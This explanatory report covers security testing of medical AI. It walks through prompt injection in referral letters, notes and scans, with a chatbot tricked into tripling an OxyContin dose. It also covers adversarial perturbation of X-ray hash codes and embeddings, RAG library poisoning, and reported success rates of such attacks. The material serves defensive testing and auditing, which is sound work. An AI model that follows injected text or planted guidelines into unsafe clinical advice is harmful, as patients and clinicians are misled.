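# Continuous security testing of medical AI in use: red-teaming, embedding and hash-space attacks, and who should test and audit

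## What does security testing of a medical AI system cover?

Security testing of a medical AI system means attacking it, with the owner's permission, to find out how a hostile person could make it fail. The tests cover the whole clinical AI system in use at a hospital: the model, the documents it reads, its search index, any store of earlier answers, the tools it can operate and the screen clinicians see. Testing in which people or programs play the attacker is called red-teaming. Testing is continuous when testers repeat it on a schedule, and after defined changes such as a new model version, for as long as the system is in use.

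Clinical AI comes in three broad kinds. An image classifier takes a scan or photograph and returns a label or a score, such as the probability that a mole is malignant. A language-model assistant reads and writes text. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of triage tools in emergency departments and scribes that draft consultation notes. An agent can also act, for instance by changing a medication list or placing a referral in the patient record. An attacker can do more harm when the software has more permissions, so Goh and colleagues want a clinician to approve any high-impact action before the software carries it out.

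In an early case of AI that acts, a Utah state pilot lets software from Doctronic, a New York start-up, renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), an April letter to the state's medical licensing board, sets out the pilot's stages. At first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the next stage, a physician reviews each renewal soon after it is issued, and in the last, only a random sample. Eleven of the board's fourteen members had asked for the pilot to be suspended, but the department declined. Doctors were still wary of the pilot in July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

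### Attack, error and drift

Hospitals and regulators check medical AI in two other ways that are easy to confuse with security testing. Accuracy validation runs the system on cases with known answers and counts how many it gets right. Drift monitoring looks for a loss of accuracy after launch, as scanners, patients or record-keeping habits change. Neither tests the system against someone trying to make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise classifies only deliberate attacks and excludes ordinary inaccuracy.

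The Utah pilot of Doctronic's system shows that a medical AI can be checked extensively for accuracy without being tested for security. Doctronic's proposal, printed in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2%. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported critics' complaint that the company's figure of more than 99% agreement on prescriptions has not been peer reviewed. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over ordinary patients with ordinary requests, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. A system can handle 992 of 1,000 normal cases correctly and still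 fail every time someone types a particular sentence, because that sentence never appears among the 1,000.

The same goes for the benchmarks in the agreement, which include approval rates, agreement with physicians, escalations to a human and patient satisfaction. These are sensible measures, and they would reveal some attacks. For example, a physician who reads every renewal should catch a tripled dose, whatever caused it. In the last phase, however, the pilot plans to review only 5–10% of renewals each month. A single manipulated renewal would then have at most a 10% chance of being reviewed, so the pilot would depend on its other safeguards, such as pharmacists and automated monitoring, to detect it.

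Validation can also miss tampering that happened before launch. Goh and colleagues point out that models trained on poisoned data (deliberately corrupted text) score about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

### Why a penetration test is not enough

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into software or networks, for example by stealing a password or taking over a server. Clinical AI needs this as much as any other hospital software. But an attacker can also make a language model do what they want without stealing a password or taking over a server.

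*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical case from outside medicine, in which an AI assistant sorts security alerts for a company. Without breaking into any system, an attacker plants instructions in content that the assistant will later retrieve. The assistant follows the instructions instead of treating the text as evidence, and marks a serious incident as minor, so no human analyst hears about it. A tester who looked only for stolen credentials and exploited servers would pass this system. It would fail under the paper's definition, which counts an attack as a penetration when a feasible route leads from a stated attacker to observable behaviour that defeats the system's purpose. This standard is stricter than checking whether the model said something bad, and the difference matters for reading the medical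 case.

In January 2026 the security firm Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot using only conversation. The testers got the chatbot to disclose its hidden instructions, which revealed the cutoff date of its medical knowledge, and then gave it invented regulatory updates from after that date. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the chatbot then tripled the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and accepted that the authorities had suspended Covid-19 vaccines. A test limited to server break-ins would have missed these failures. Doctronic told Axios that its programmes include ongoing adversarial testing.

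Mindgard's test showed that a conversation could steer the medical statements of Doctronic's public chatbot, but not that anyone could obtain a wrong prescription in Utah. The finding is less serious than the headline suggests if Doctronic's account is accurate. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), co-chief executive Matt Pavelle replied that the Utah version takes the drug from the patient's records, checks the dose against outside clinical databases, and can renew only 190 listed medicines, which exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin. He said that unsafe text in a chat window doesn't authorise a prescription. Mindgard's founder answered that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Someone would have to attack the pilot system itself, with its record lookups and dose checks in place, to find out whether it could issue a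 wrong prescription.

The opposite mistake is to test the model and ignore the software around it. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) compared 69 papers on conventional red-teaming with 99 on AI red-teaming. None of the conventional papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported the scanning, vulnerability analysis or software exploitation that a conventional team would do. Sinha and colleagues want joint teams because real attackers use whichever weakness is easiest. Others would keep the two fields separate because they think AI differs too much from ordinary software for the older methods to fit. For a hospital product, the case for joint teams looks stronger, because a failure can depend on weaknesses in both the AI and the ordinary software. HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes such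 a failure in an unnamed AI scribe that had several security certificates. Text planted in a medical record worked together with an ordinary flaw in the software that produced PDFs. HiddenLayer is a security vendor, and its account is unverified.

A buyer can't tell from the word "red-teaming" alone which kind of testing was done. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on its scope, structure or assessment criteria. In medicine the term often covers a search for plain errors. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, describes one exercise with ChatGPT in which 20.1% of the responses contained inappropriate content, and hallucinations (confident statements with no basis) made up about half of those responses. The exercise was useful, but it was closer to validation with hard questions than to a test against an adversary. *MedAIScout* (Dharmalingam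 and Mitra) finds that current red-teaming of medical devices that use machine learning often overlooks threats specific to the model.

### Attackers, access and success

A threat model removes much of this vagueness by stating who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. One attacker might be a patient who edits a referral letter before sending it in, and another might be an employee who can upload documents to the hospital's guideline library. A system may withstand the patient's attack but not the employee's, so a test result means little unless the threat model is stated.

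A threat model includes how much the attacker knows. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* places white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, at one end of the scale and black-box attackers, who have only limited access, at the other. A black-box attacker types things in and reads what comes out, as any user of a public chatbot can. A white-box attacker also has the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and can calculate which small change to an input will move the output furthest. Hospitals sometimes expose more of their systems than they realise. Goh and colleagues note that privacy rules push health systems towards openly available models that they can run on their own machines, and an attacker can download the same model.

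Testers report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce what the attacker wanted. A language model may answer the same input differently from run to run, so a single reply, whether alarming or safe, is weak evidence. Automated testing makes large numbers of attempts practical. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which one model generates attacks, the target responds, and another model judges whether the attack worked.

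An attack's success rate depends on the attack as well as the system. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment on extracting hidden instructions in which using a conversation of several turns raised the average success rate across ten models from 17.7% to 86.2%. Even an attack with a low success rate can be likely to succeed if it is repeated. If an attack works 1.5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%.

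### Embeddings and hash codes

Many clinical AI systems rely heavily on search, which compares representations of documents and images instead of the originals. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together. Two differently worded questions about the same drug dose should get nearby embeddings. A hash code is a short string of bits that a program computes from an item to find or compare it quickly. For image search, designers choose a method that gives similar pictures similar codes, and they measure closeness by the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two codes differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one bit, so their distance is one. A collision occurs when two different items receive the same code or codes that the system treats as a match.

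An attacker who can influence a system's embeddings or hash codes may not need to manipulate the model through prompts, because making the search return the wrong document may be enough. "Hash-space attack" is not a settled term in the security literature; here it means any attack that controls which embedding, hash code or table entry a system matches or retrieves.

### An example hospital assistant

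A hypothetical hospital assistant illustrates the parts that security testing covers. It reads referral letters, answers questions using a library of clinical guidelines, reuses earlier answers, and finds past X-rays that resemble a new one. It advises clinicians but cannot write to the patient record.

Suppose a family doctor refers a patient with a small lung nodule, and a chest physician at the hospital asks the assistant how soon to repeat the scan. The assistant extracts the text of the referral letter, restates the physician's question in general terms without the patient's name, and computes an embedding of the restated question. It then compares this embedding with those of earlier questions in its semantic cache, which also stores their answers. If it finds a close enough match, it reuses the stored answer without searching the library.

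If the assistant finds no match in its cache, it searches the library for the guideline passages whose embeddings are nearest to the question's, and the language model writes an answer from them. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant caches the new answer for reuse. Meanwhile, it computes a hash code for the patient's X-ray and retrieves the archived images whose hash codes are closest to it in Hamming distance, along with their reports. The language model combines the letter, the guideline answer and the old reports into a reply, which the physician reads.

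An attacker could reach this process at seven points.

| Point | What an attacker could change | Who could get there |
|---|---|---|
| Referral letter | Text in the file, including text that a human reader would not see | Anyone who writes, forwards or edits a letter, including the patient |
| Question box | The wording of the question | A user, or an intruder with a user's password |
| Semantic cache | The stored answers, or which of them a question matches | A user whose questions fill the cache, or an insider |
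| Guideline library | A document, or the wording that places its embedding near a common question | Staff who upload guidelines, or an outside publisher whose pages the hospital copies |
| X-ray search | The new image, and with it the hash code, or the images and reports in the archive | Anyone who handles image files on their way in, or an insider |
| Language model | The parameters, through corrupted training data or a tampered download | The supplier, or someone further up the supply chain |
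| Surrounding software | Accounts, servers and databases | A conventional intruder |

A standard penetration test concentrates on the surrounding software. Hash-space attacks target the cache, the guideline library and the X-ray search. These parts of the system also interact, which is a good reason to test them together. If someone plants a false guideline in the library and the assistant uses it to answer a question, that answer goes into the cache. Even if the hospital then deletes the guideline, the assistant will keep giving the false answer until someone clears the cache.

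## How can text and images fed to a medical AI system mislead it?

An attacker can put misleading content into the letters and X-rays that the hospital assistant receives from outside. To mislead a language model, the attacker can insert an instruction, which is called prompt injection, or a false medical statement. An image classifier can't follow instructions, so the attacker changes the image's pixels.

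### Why a language model confuses data with instructions

A language model receives one sequence of text containing the developer's standing instructions, the physician's question, the referral letter and any guideline passages that the search found. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give their own instructions priority. The training makes the model likely to follow this priority, but nothing in the software enforces it.

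Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no equivalent separation, because any word they read can affect what they write. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, points out that ordinary data tampering can therefore become prompt injection once the data enters a prompt.

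Medical text makes the problem harder because clinical letters are full of legitimate requests, such as a family doctor asking the hospital to "please repeat the scan in three months". The assistant has to use that sentence and disregard a planted one that may look much the same.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. Goh and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a poorly secured assistant to ignore its rules and list every patient with HIV. They distinguish this from jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards with role-play, hypothetical questions or odd phrasing.

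*CARES* (2025) is a benchmark for hostile requests of this kind. Its more than 18,000 prompts cover eight medical safety principles and four levels of harm, in direct, indirect, obfuscated and role-play versions. The scoring also penalises a model for refusing harmless requests, since otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Current models were significantly vulnerable to requests that had been disguised without changing their meaning, so a tester who tries only plain wording will overestimate a system's safety. This matters most for public chatbots, because hospital users are usually clinicians who have no wish to attack the system.

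Attackers can use indirect injection to mislead an agent even when its user has a legitimate task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes an attacker who controls content in an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no authority to direct the agent but influences it anyway. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only has to place content in a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will read. The survey cites general, non-medical benchmarks in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time across leading models.

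### An experiment with 108 attacks

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025) measured how often injected text led commercial models to recommend unsafe treatments. The study used 12 scenarios in which a patient consults a chatbot. The unsafe treatment was moderately harmful in three scenarios (such as red ginseng for diabetes), highly harmful in four (such as oxycodone, an opioid, for a severe cough), and extremely harmful in five (such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy).

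The injected text took two forms. For the moderate and high levels, it used the patient's own details to make the treatment seem reasonable. For the extremely high level, it presented fabricated meta-analyses or guideline excerpts attributed to reputable sources.

Each conversation had six turns. The attack altered the patient's request for treatment at turn 3, the model made its main recommendation at turn 4, the patient asked about safety at turn 5, and the model gave follow-up advice at turn 6. Only 108 of the study's 216 dialogues contained an attack (12 scenarios, each run three times on each of three models), and the other 108 were controls.

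| Model | Attacked dialogues | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 30 | 14 |
| All three | 108 | 102 (94.4%) | 75 (69.4%) |

Without an attack, the models gave unsafe advice at turn 4 in only 4 of 108 dialogues (3.7%), so the injected text clearly caused the failures. The models often kept to the unsafe advice after the patient asked about safety, but the attack doesn't fully explain why. In the opioid scenarios, 18 of 36 attacked dialogues ended with inappropriate advice, but so did 10 of 36 control dialogues.

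The abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for the extremely high level, and the text gives 93.3% (42 of 45) for the high level. These figures seem to be swapped, because the extremely high level has five scenarios with nine attacks each, which makes 45 dialogues, not 36. The six failed attacks, all on Claude 3 Haiku, also suggest a swap, since three were for thalidomide and three were for opioids in the high-harm group. The right figure for the most dangerous scenarios is probably 93.3%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

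Those three were small, cheap models. In October 2025 the team also tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five of five attempts each and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five, while none did so in five control runs. The test included only 15 attacks, all on one scenario, and a model that failed half the time would still fail all five attempts in about one test in 32, so the 100% rates are imprecise. But the results show that the safeguards of all three models could fail on one of the best-known dangerous drugs in medicine.

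I would put less weight on the route of attack.

The flagship test simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden text to the first message. An attacker with that much control over a browser could probably change the chatbot's answer on the screen without misleading the model. So the test is better evidence of how the models handle false text than of how a real attacker would proceed.

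OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released successors to all six models, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on their current flagships. Later medical studies use other models and tasks, so they can't show whether this weakness has shrunk.

### How much harm the answers would do

One of those later studies, by a different team, is the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (*MPIB*; Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026). Of its 9,697 items, 644 are direct injections and 582 are indirect ones, placed in documents such as a false guideline update. The rest are harmless or borderline questions. A judge model rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, and a rating of 3 or more counts as serious.

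Across 13 openly available models without added defences, direct injections led to seriously harmful answers in 64.2% to 98.5% of cases, and indirect injections in 1.6% to 64.1%. Qwen-2.5-32B had the lowest rate for indirect injections, but 59.4% of its answers to them were at least moderately harmful. Extra training on medical text didn't reliably help, as the medical models Meditron and MMed-Llama were among the worst.

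These percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The 8,515 judgements of attacks cover 13 models in five configurations, which leaves 131 attacks for each combination. The judge model also produced unusable output for 27.2% of the judgements, and MPIB counted all of these as harmful, so the true rates could be much lower. MPIB also gives the model the poisoned document directly, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could get a search to find it.

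### False statements in clinical notes

An attacker who can edit a medical record may be able to mislead an AI system without inserting an instruction. In February 2026, Omar and colleagues published a study in The Lancet Digital Health on how often language models accept false medical claims. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians inserted one invented recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. The researchers then asked the models to identify any incorrect or fabricated information.

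Even with that request, the models accepted the false recommendation in 46.1% of cases, compared with 8.9% for health myths taken from Reddit, according to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models treated this as ordinary guidance. The hospital's press release gives the size of the study as nine models and over a million prompts, but Dennstädt gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, as does *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, which cites the study.

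The researchers plausibly attribute the gap between notes and Reddit posts to the authority of clinical language, but the two sets also contained different claims. Drinking cold milk for a sore gullet is easier to believe in than some of the remedies in the Reddit myths, such as putting garlic in the rectum. The tests that varied only the framing provide better evidence. Acceptance rose when the prompt attributed a claim to a senior clinician, and fell by almost 20 percentage points when the prompt said that many people supported it.

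Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those above 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. A hospital that chooses a small model to run on its own machines may therefore face more of this risk.

### Instructions hidden in medical images

Models that read both text and images can follow instructions written into an image. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this with CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and tissue slides from 18 confirmed cancers. In 594 attacks, they told the models to overlook the cancer, placing the instruction in the text prompt, in the image itself or in the image shown just before it.

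| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attack success rates, 33% to 67%, roughly match the differences between the two columns. The first column matters too, because a model that misses at least one obvious cancer in six isn't ready for clinical use even if nobody attacks it.

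Some of the injected text was tiny or nearly the same shade as its background, so a person would be unlikely to notice it. This text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast made the attack much weaker on the two Claude models. Hospitals often receive scans from outside practices on a disc or through a server, so an attacker could alter the files before they arrive.

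All four models are old now. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested somewhat newer ones on 100 clips of surgical video. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 80% accuracy without an attack. False text in the prompt reduced its accuracy to 45%, and false text on screen for the whole clip reduced it to 50%. False text shown only briefly reduced it much less, to 71% when it appeared at the start of the clip and 73% at the end.

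The attacks could also create false alarms. When an overlay falsely indicated bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL correctly assessed only 3% of the clips without bleeding, down from 70%. That test used ten clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the drop is too large to be an accident. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally flagged that the text on screen didn't match the video, which is useful, but hospitals can't yet rely on it.

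### Adversarial examples against image classifiers

An image classifier that returns only a label or score can still be wrong because of an attacker's changes to the pixels. In an adversarial example, the changes are too small for a person to notice. The usual definition is

x′ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Here x is the original image, δ is the change, x′ is the altered image, f is the classifier, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, the attacker can make each pixel at most two steps lighter or darker. Random noise of that size usually has no effect. The attacker instead chooses whether to lighten or darken each pixel so that thousands of tiny changes all move the classifier's score in the same direction.

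A white-box attacker can calculate those directions, while a black-box attacker can train a substitute classifier, attack that, and hope the altered image also fools the real one. In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) tested the substitute method on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node slides. The attacks became considerably weaker when the substitute's training data differed from the target's, and weaker still when the two networks also had different designs.

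Developers often start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and then train it further on medical images. When both the target and the substitute started this way, attacks could transfer far more easily, even between different designs. A hospital that keeps its model secret can therefore still be exposed if the supplier built it from a network that anyone can download.

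Bortsova and colleagues advise developers not to rely only on standard components and public data, and to keep design details secret. Secrecy helps against outsiders but does little against an employee of the supplier. Testing with only a poorly matched substitute also makes the system look safer than it is, so the researchers recommend testing with several degrees of attacker knowledge. Their review of earlier work found that almost all technical defences stopped only some attacks, or failed once the attacker knew about them.

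### What defences at the input achieve

For language models, the obvious defences are to filter out suspicious text and to separate instructions from data more clearly. In *The Model Knows Better*, an October 2026 preprint, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner compared seven existing defences on medical exam questions. They added one misleading passage to each case, using two kinds of attack that gave the model an instruction and six that tried to persuade it. The table shows how often two models, each working alone, changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice.

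| Defence | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| Warning in the prompt | 20.1% | 51.0% |
| Markers around the data | 30.3% | 53.6% |
| Filter that blocks suspect records (PromptGuard 2) | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| Filter that removes suspect text (PromptArmor) | 14.3% | 17.7% |
| Model trained to follow only trusted instructions (Meta-SecAlign) | not tested | 48.9% |
| Separate check against the patient's findings | 4.1% | 5.6% |

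Filtering helps, but attacks still succeed at a rate few hospitals would accept. The system also gives no answer for a blocked record, so an attacker could plant suspicious text just to stop the assistant from processing a patient's file.

Separating data from instructions did little to stop the attacks. Markers around the data made no useful difference, and Meta-SecAlign lowered attack success by only about three points while accuracy on unattacked cases fell from 83.2% to 76.5%. This is probably because these methods target instructions, and most of the attacks contained none. In a test with a team of AI agents, the best existing defence for each attack stopped both kinds of attack that gave instructions, but a false note citing a consensus of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. The extra agents weren't a dependable safeguard, since they all read the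 same false note.

Sakib and colleagues then asked the models that had followed a false passage to check it separately against the patient's symptoms and test results, and the models rejected it in 84–89% of cases. The team's own defence, in the last row of the table, builds on this by separating findings from clinical judgements and removing any judgement that the findings don't support. They report that it also holds up against attackers who know about it. The gains were smaller on MPIB's free-text cases, where harmful answers fell from 27–33% to 12–20%. A forged test result seems harder for this defence to handle, because it treats findings as the evidence.

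A defence can also make things worse. In MPIB, Lee, Jang and Choi told models to prioritise the system's instructions, and the rate of serious harm from direct attacks on MedGemma-4B rose from 88.1% to 100%. A combination of filters raised the share of harmless questions that Meditron-70B refused from 16.0% to 33.6%. For images, Clusmann and colleagues found that adding an instruction to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but didn't protect the other three models. A hospital therefore has to test a defence on the model it uses.

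Limits on tool permissions instead restrict what a misled system can do. If Doctronic's list of 190 renewable medicines works as the company describes, no injected text can make the Utah system renew OxyContin. Injected text might still get it to renew a listed medicine for a patient who shouldn't take it, unless another check catches the error. Goh and colleagues want a clinician to approve high-impact actions, but this has a similar weakness, since it works only if the clinician notices the problem.

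Permissions offer even less protection when the harm comes from the advice itself. The hypothetical hospital assistant can't write to the patient record, but a physician who believes its answer can still order the wrong treatment. The medical experiments on injected text measured wrong answers rather than wrong actions, so they don't show how much harm tighter permissions would prevent.

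## How can an attacker manipulate search by embeddings or hash codes?

Filtering the text that a model reads doesn't protect the search that chooses that text. The hypothetical hospital assistant finds similar past X-rays by their hash codes, so someone who can change a new X-ray's code can make the assistant retrieve the wrong reports, even if every report in the archive is genuine.

### How deep hashing works

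In deep hashing, a neural network computes the codes. Developers usually train it on labelled images so that images with the same label get similar codes. Given an X-ray, the network produces one number for each bit of the code, and the program keeps only the signs. For example, outputs of 0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and −0.8 become 1, 0, 1 and 0. The third bit is the easiest for an attacker to flip, because its output only has to fall from 0.1 to just below zero.

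The search then ranks the archive by Hamming distance. With the bits written as +1 and −1, the distance between two K-bit codes a and b is

D(a, b) = ½(K − a·b),

where a·b adds 1 for every bit that matches and subtracts 1 for every bit that differs. Two 8-bit codes that differ in one bit have a·b = 7 − 1 = 6, so their distance is ½(8 − 6) = 1.

An 8-bit code has only 256 possible values, so in an archive of 100,000 X-rays, an average of about 390 would share each code, and the search couldn't rank those against each other. A 32-bit code has more than four billion possible values. A search that accepts anything within two bits of the query accepts 529 of them: the query's own code, the 32 that differ from it in one bit and the 496 that differ in two. If the archive's codes were random, the chance that any of the 100,000 X-rays would be that close is only about 1%. But training gives similar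 images similar codes, so a genuine X-ray should have close neighbours.

Researchers have proposed deep hashing for searching large archives of chest X-rays. Some of their networks focus on the diseased part of the image, and one is designed to protect patients' privacy when an outside company hosts the archive.

### Pushing a query away or pulling it towards a target

An untargeted attack pushes the query's code away from the images the search should find. A targeted attack pulls it towards a class the attacker has chosen. For the patient with a lung nodule, an untargeted attack might bring up irrelevant old cases, while a targeted one might bring up cases in which the nodule proved harmless.

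Both attacks change the image x into x′ without altering any pixel by more than ε:

- untargeted: choose x′ to make D(F(x′), b\*) as large as possible
- targeted: choose x′ to make D(F(x′), bₜ) as small as possible

Here F is the hashing network, b\* is a code that represents the images the search should find, and bₜ is a code that represents the attacker's chosen class.

Attacks on image classifiers don't carry over directly to hashing networks, as *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains. To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to move the image across the boundary between two labels. A hashing network outputs no label, and the attacker has to move the image into or out of a whole cluster of codes. The attacker therefore needs a substitute for the label, which b\* and bₜ provide.

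The sign step is a second obstacle because a tiny change to the image usually flips no bits, so the attacker can't tell from the code whether the change helped. Attackers therefore replace the sign with a smooth curve while they calculate what changes to make to the image.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval*, found a quick way to calculate b\*. A weighted vote decides each bit, with images similar to the query counting towards their own value of the bit and dissimilar images counting against theirs. This gives the code closest to the similar images and furthest from the dissimilar ones. They built their untargeted attack, PgA, to measure how well hashing systems resist attack.

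### Results on everyday photographs

Wang and colleagues tested PgA on three public photo collections, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. They measured mean average precision (MAP), which is 100% if every relevant image ranks above every irrelevant one. *DiffHash* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the same three collections for a targeted attack, in which a written description of the target image guides the changes. Its measure, t-MAP, counts images from the attacker's chosen class as relevant, so a high score means the attack worked. The table gives the results for 32-bit codes. The two teams attacked different networks, so the table doesn't show which attack is stronger.

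| Photo collection | MAP before PgA | MAP after PgA | t-MAP before DiffHash | t-MAP after DiffHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 81.35% | 15.18% | 42.82% | 62.67% |
| NUS-WIDE | 76.72% | 11.53% | 26.70% | 79.97% |
| MS-COCO | 57.93% | 9.41% | 21.69% | 59.42% |

PgA took about 0.04 seconds per image on a single graphics card, so a tester could easily run it on thousands of images. It also worked on a network other than AlexNet, the 2012 design used in the table. With VGG11 and six other hashing methods, it cut MAP on NUS-WIDE from between 77% and 82% to between 7% and 15%. PgA needs white-box access, which a supplier's own testers have and most outsiders don't.

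Liu and colleagues also made targeted attacks on three other hashing methods, with mixed results. On MS-COCO, DiffHash raised t-MAP by 23 to 43 percentage points. On NUS-WIDE it added only 2 to 7 points, because t-MAP was already between 54% and 65% before the attack. Liu and colleagues emphasise that t-MAP stayed at roughly 60% across the collections, but the increase on MS-COCO is much better evidence that the attack works. In *HUANG*, Huang and Shen (2025) report a targeted black-box attack that usually did somewhat worse than DiffHash in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

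An attacker can also manipulate the search without changing the query. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PADHASH, which slightly alters a few training images from a category the attacker chooses and leaves their labels correct. A network trained on these images gives one particular unaltered photograph a hash code close to those of that category, so a user who searches with the photograph gets images from that category.

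In the main tests, Li and colleagues altered 100 images in the CIFAR10 collection (0.25% of the training set) or 65 in ImageNet100 (0.05%). They counted an attack as successful if more than 30% of the top 40 results came from the attacker's category. This happened in 38.6% to 89.8% of attempts, depending on the collection and the hashing method, compared with less than 2% without poisoning. MAP on other images changed by less than one percentage point, so ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the attack.

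The attacker in those tests had the considerable advantage of knowing the network's design and having 10% or 20% of its training images. When the target used a design that the attacker hadn't prepared for, the success rate fell to between 16% and 36%. When the attacker used a similar public collection instead of the real training images, the success rate was 46.9% for one hashing method and 28.7% for another.

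### From photographs to X-rays

Nobody appears to have published an attack on a hashing system for medical images, so the danger to the assistant's X-ray search is inferred from attacks on systems for everyday photographs. The inference is reasonable because the medical systems use the same kind of network and the same sign step, but the success rates could be quite different.

Chest X-rays look much more alike than holiday photographs do, and their embeddings lie close together. This might help an attacker, because wrong cases have embeddings close to the query's, or hinder one, because the right cases stay close too. A physician who gets the wrong chest X-rays may also not notice, particularly if each comes with a genuine and well-written report, whereas a user who searches with a picture of a dog and gets cars knows that something is wrong.

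Search by embeddings works on the same principle but keeps the numbers instead of only their signs, and there is direct medical evidence that it can be manipulated. *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems that take an X-ray, find related reports and pass them to a language model. It changes the X-ray so that its embedding moves towards reports of a false diagnosis and away from the correct ones. The attack is black-box and relies on several substitute models.

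Shang and colleagues tested this on pneumonia reports and on the diagnosis of oedema (fluid build-up), using three medical search models and two small language models. They report an average success rate of over 90%, and that the attack still worked against four defences that clean up or distort the incoming image. That rate depends on well-chosen attack settings, so it is closer to the attacker's best case than to a typical result.

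The attacker in this scenario wants evidence of a misdiagnosis to support a false claim against a hospital or an insurer. The attacker might well be the patient, who could alter an image on its way to the hospital.

### Planting a document in the library

In a RAG system, the attacker can add a document to the library without changing the query. The document has to rank highly in the search, and its content then has to lead the language model to give the answer the attacker wants.

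The search usually compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions, and returns the few closest entries. If attackers can guess the question, they can write a passage that closely resembles it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call it unrealistic to assume, as most earlier attacks did, that attackers know the questions in advance. Their objection seems right for X-rays, since nobody knows which patient will arrive next. It's less convincing for the guideline library, because many physicians will ask in fairly similar words how soon to repeat a scan of a lung nodule.

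The M3Att attack works without knowing the queries. It relies on medical images being similar enough to fall into a limited number of clusters. The attacker collects a sample of the library's images and sorts them into 40 clusters. The attacker then plants one entry in each cluster, with an image altered imperceptibly to lie near the cluster's centre. Most new X-rays will belong to one of the clusters, so a planted entry is likely to be nearby. The 40 entries made up less than 1% of the library in every test.

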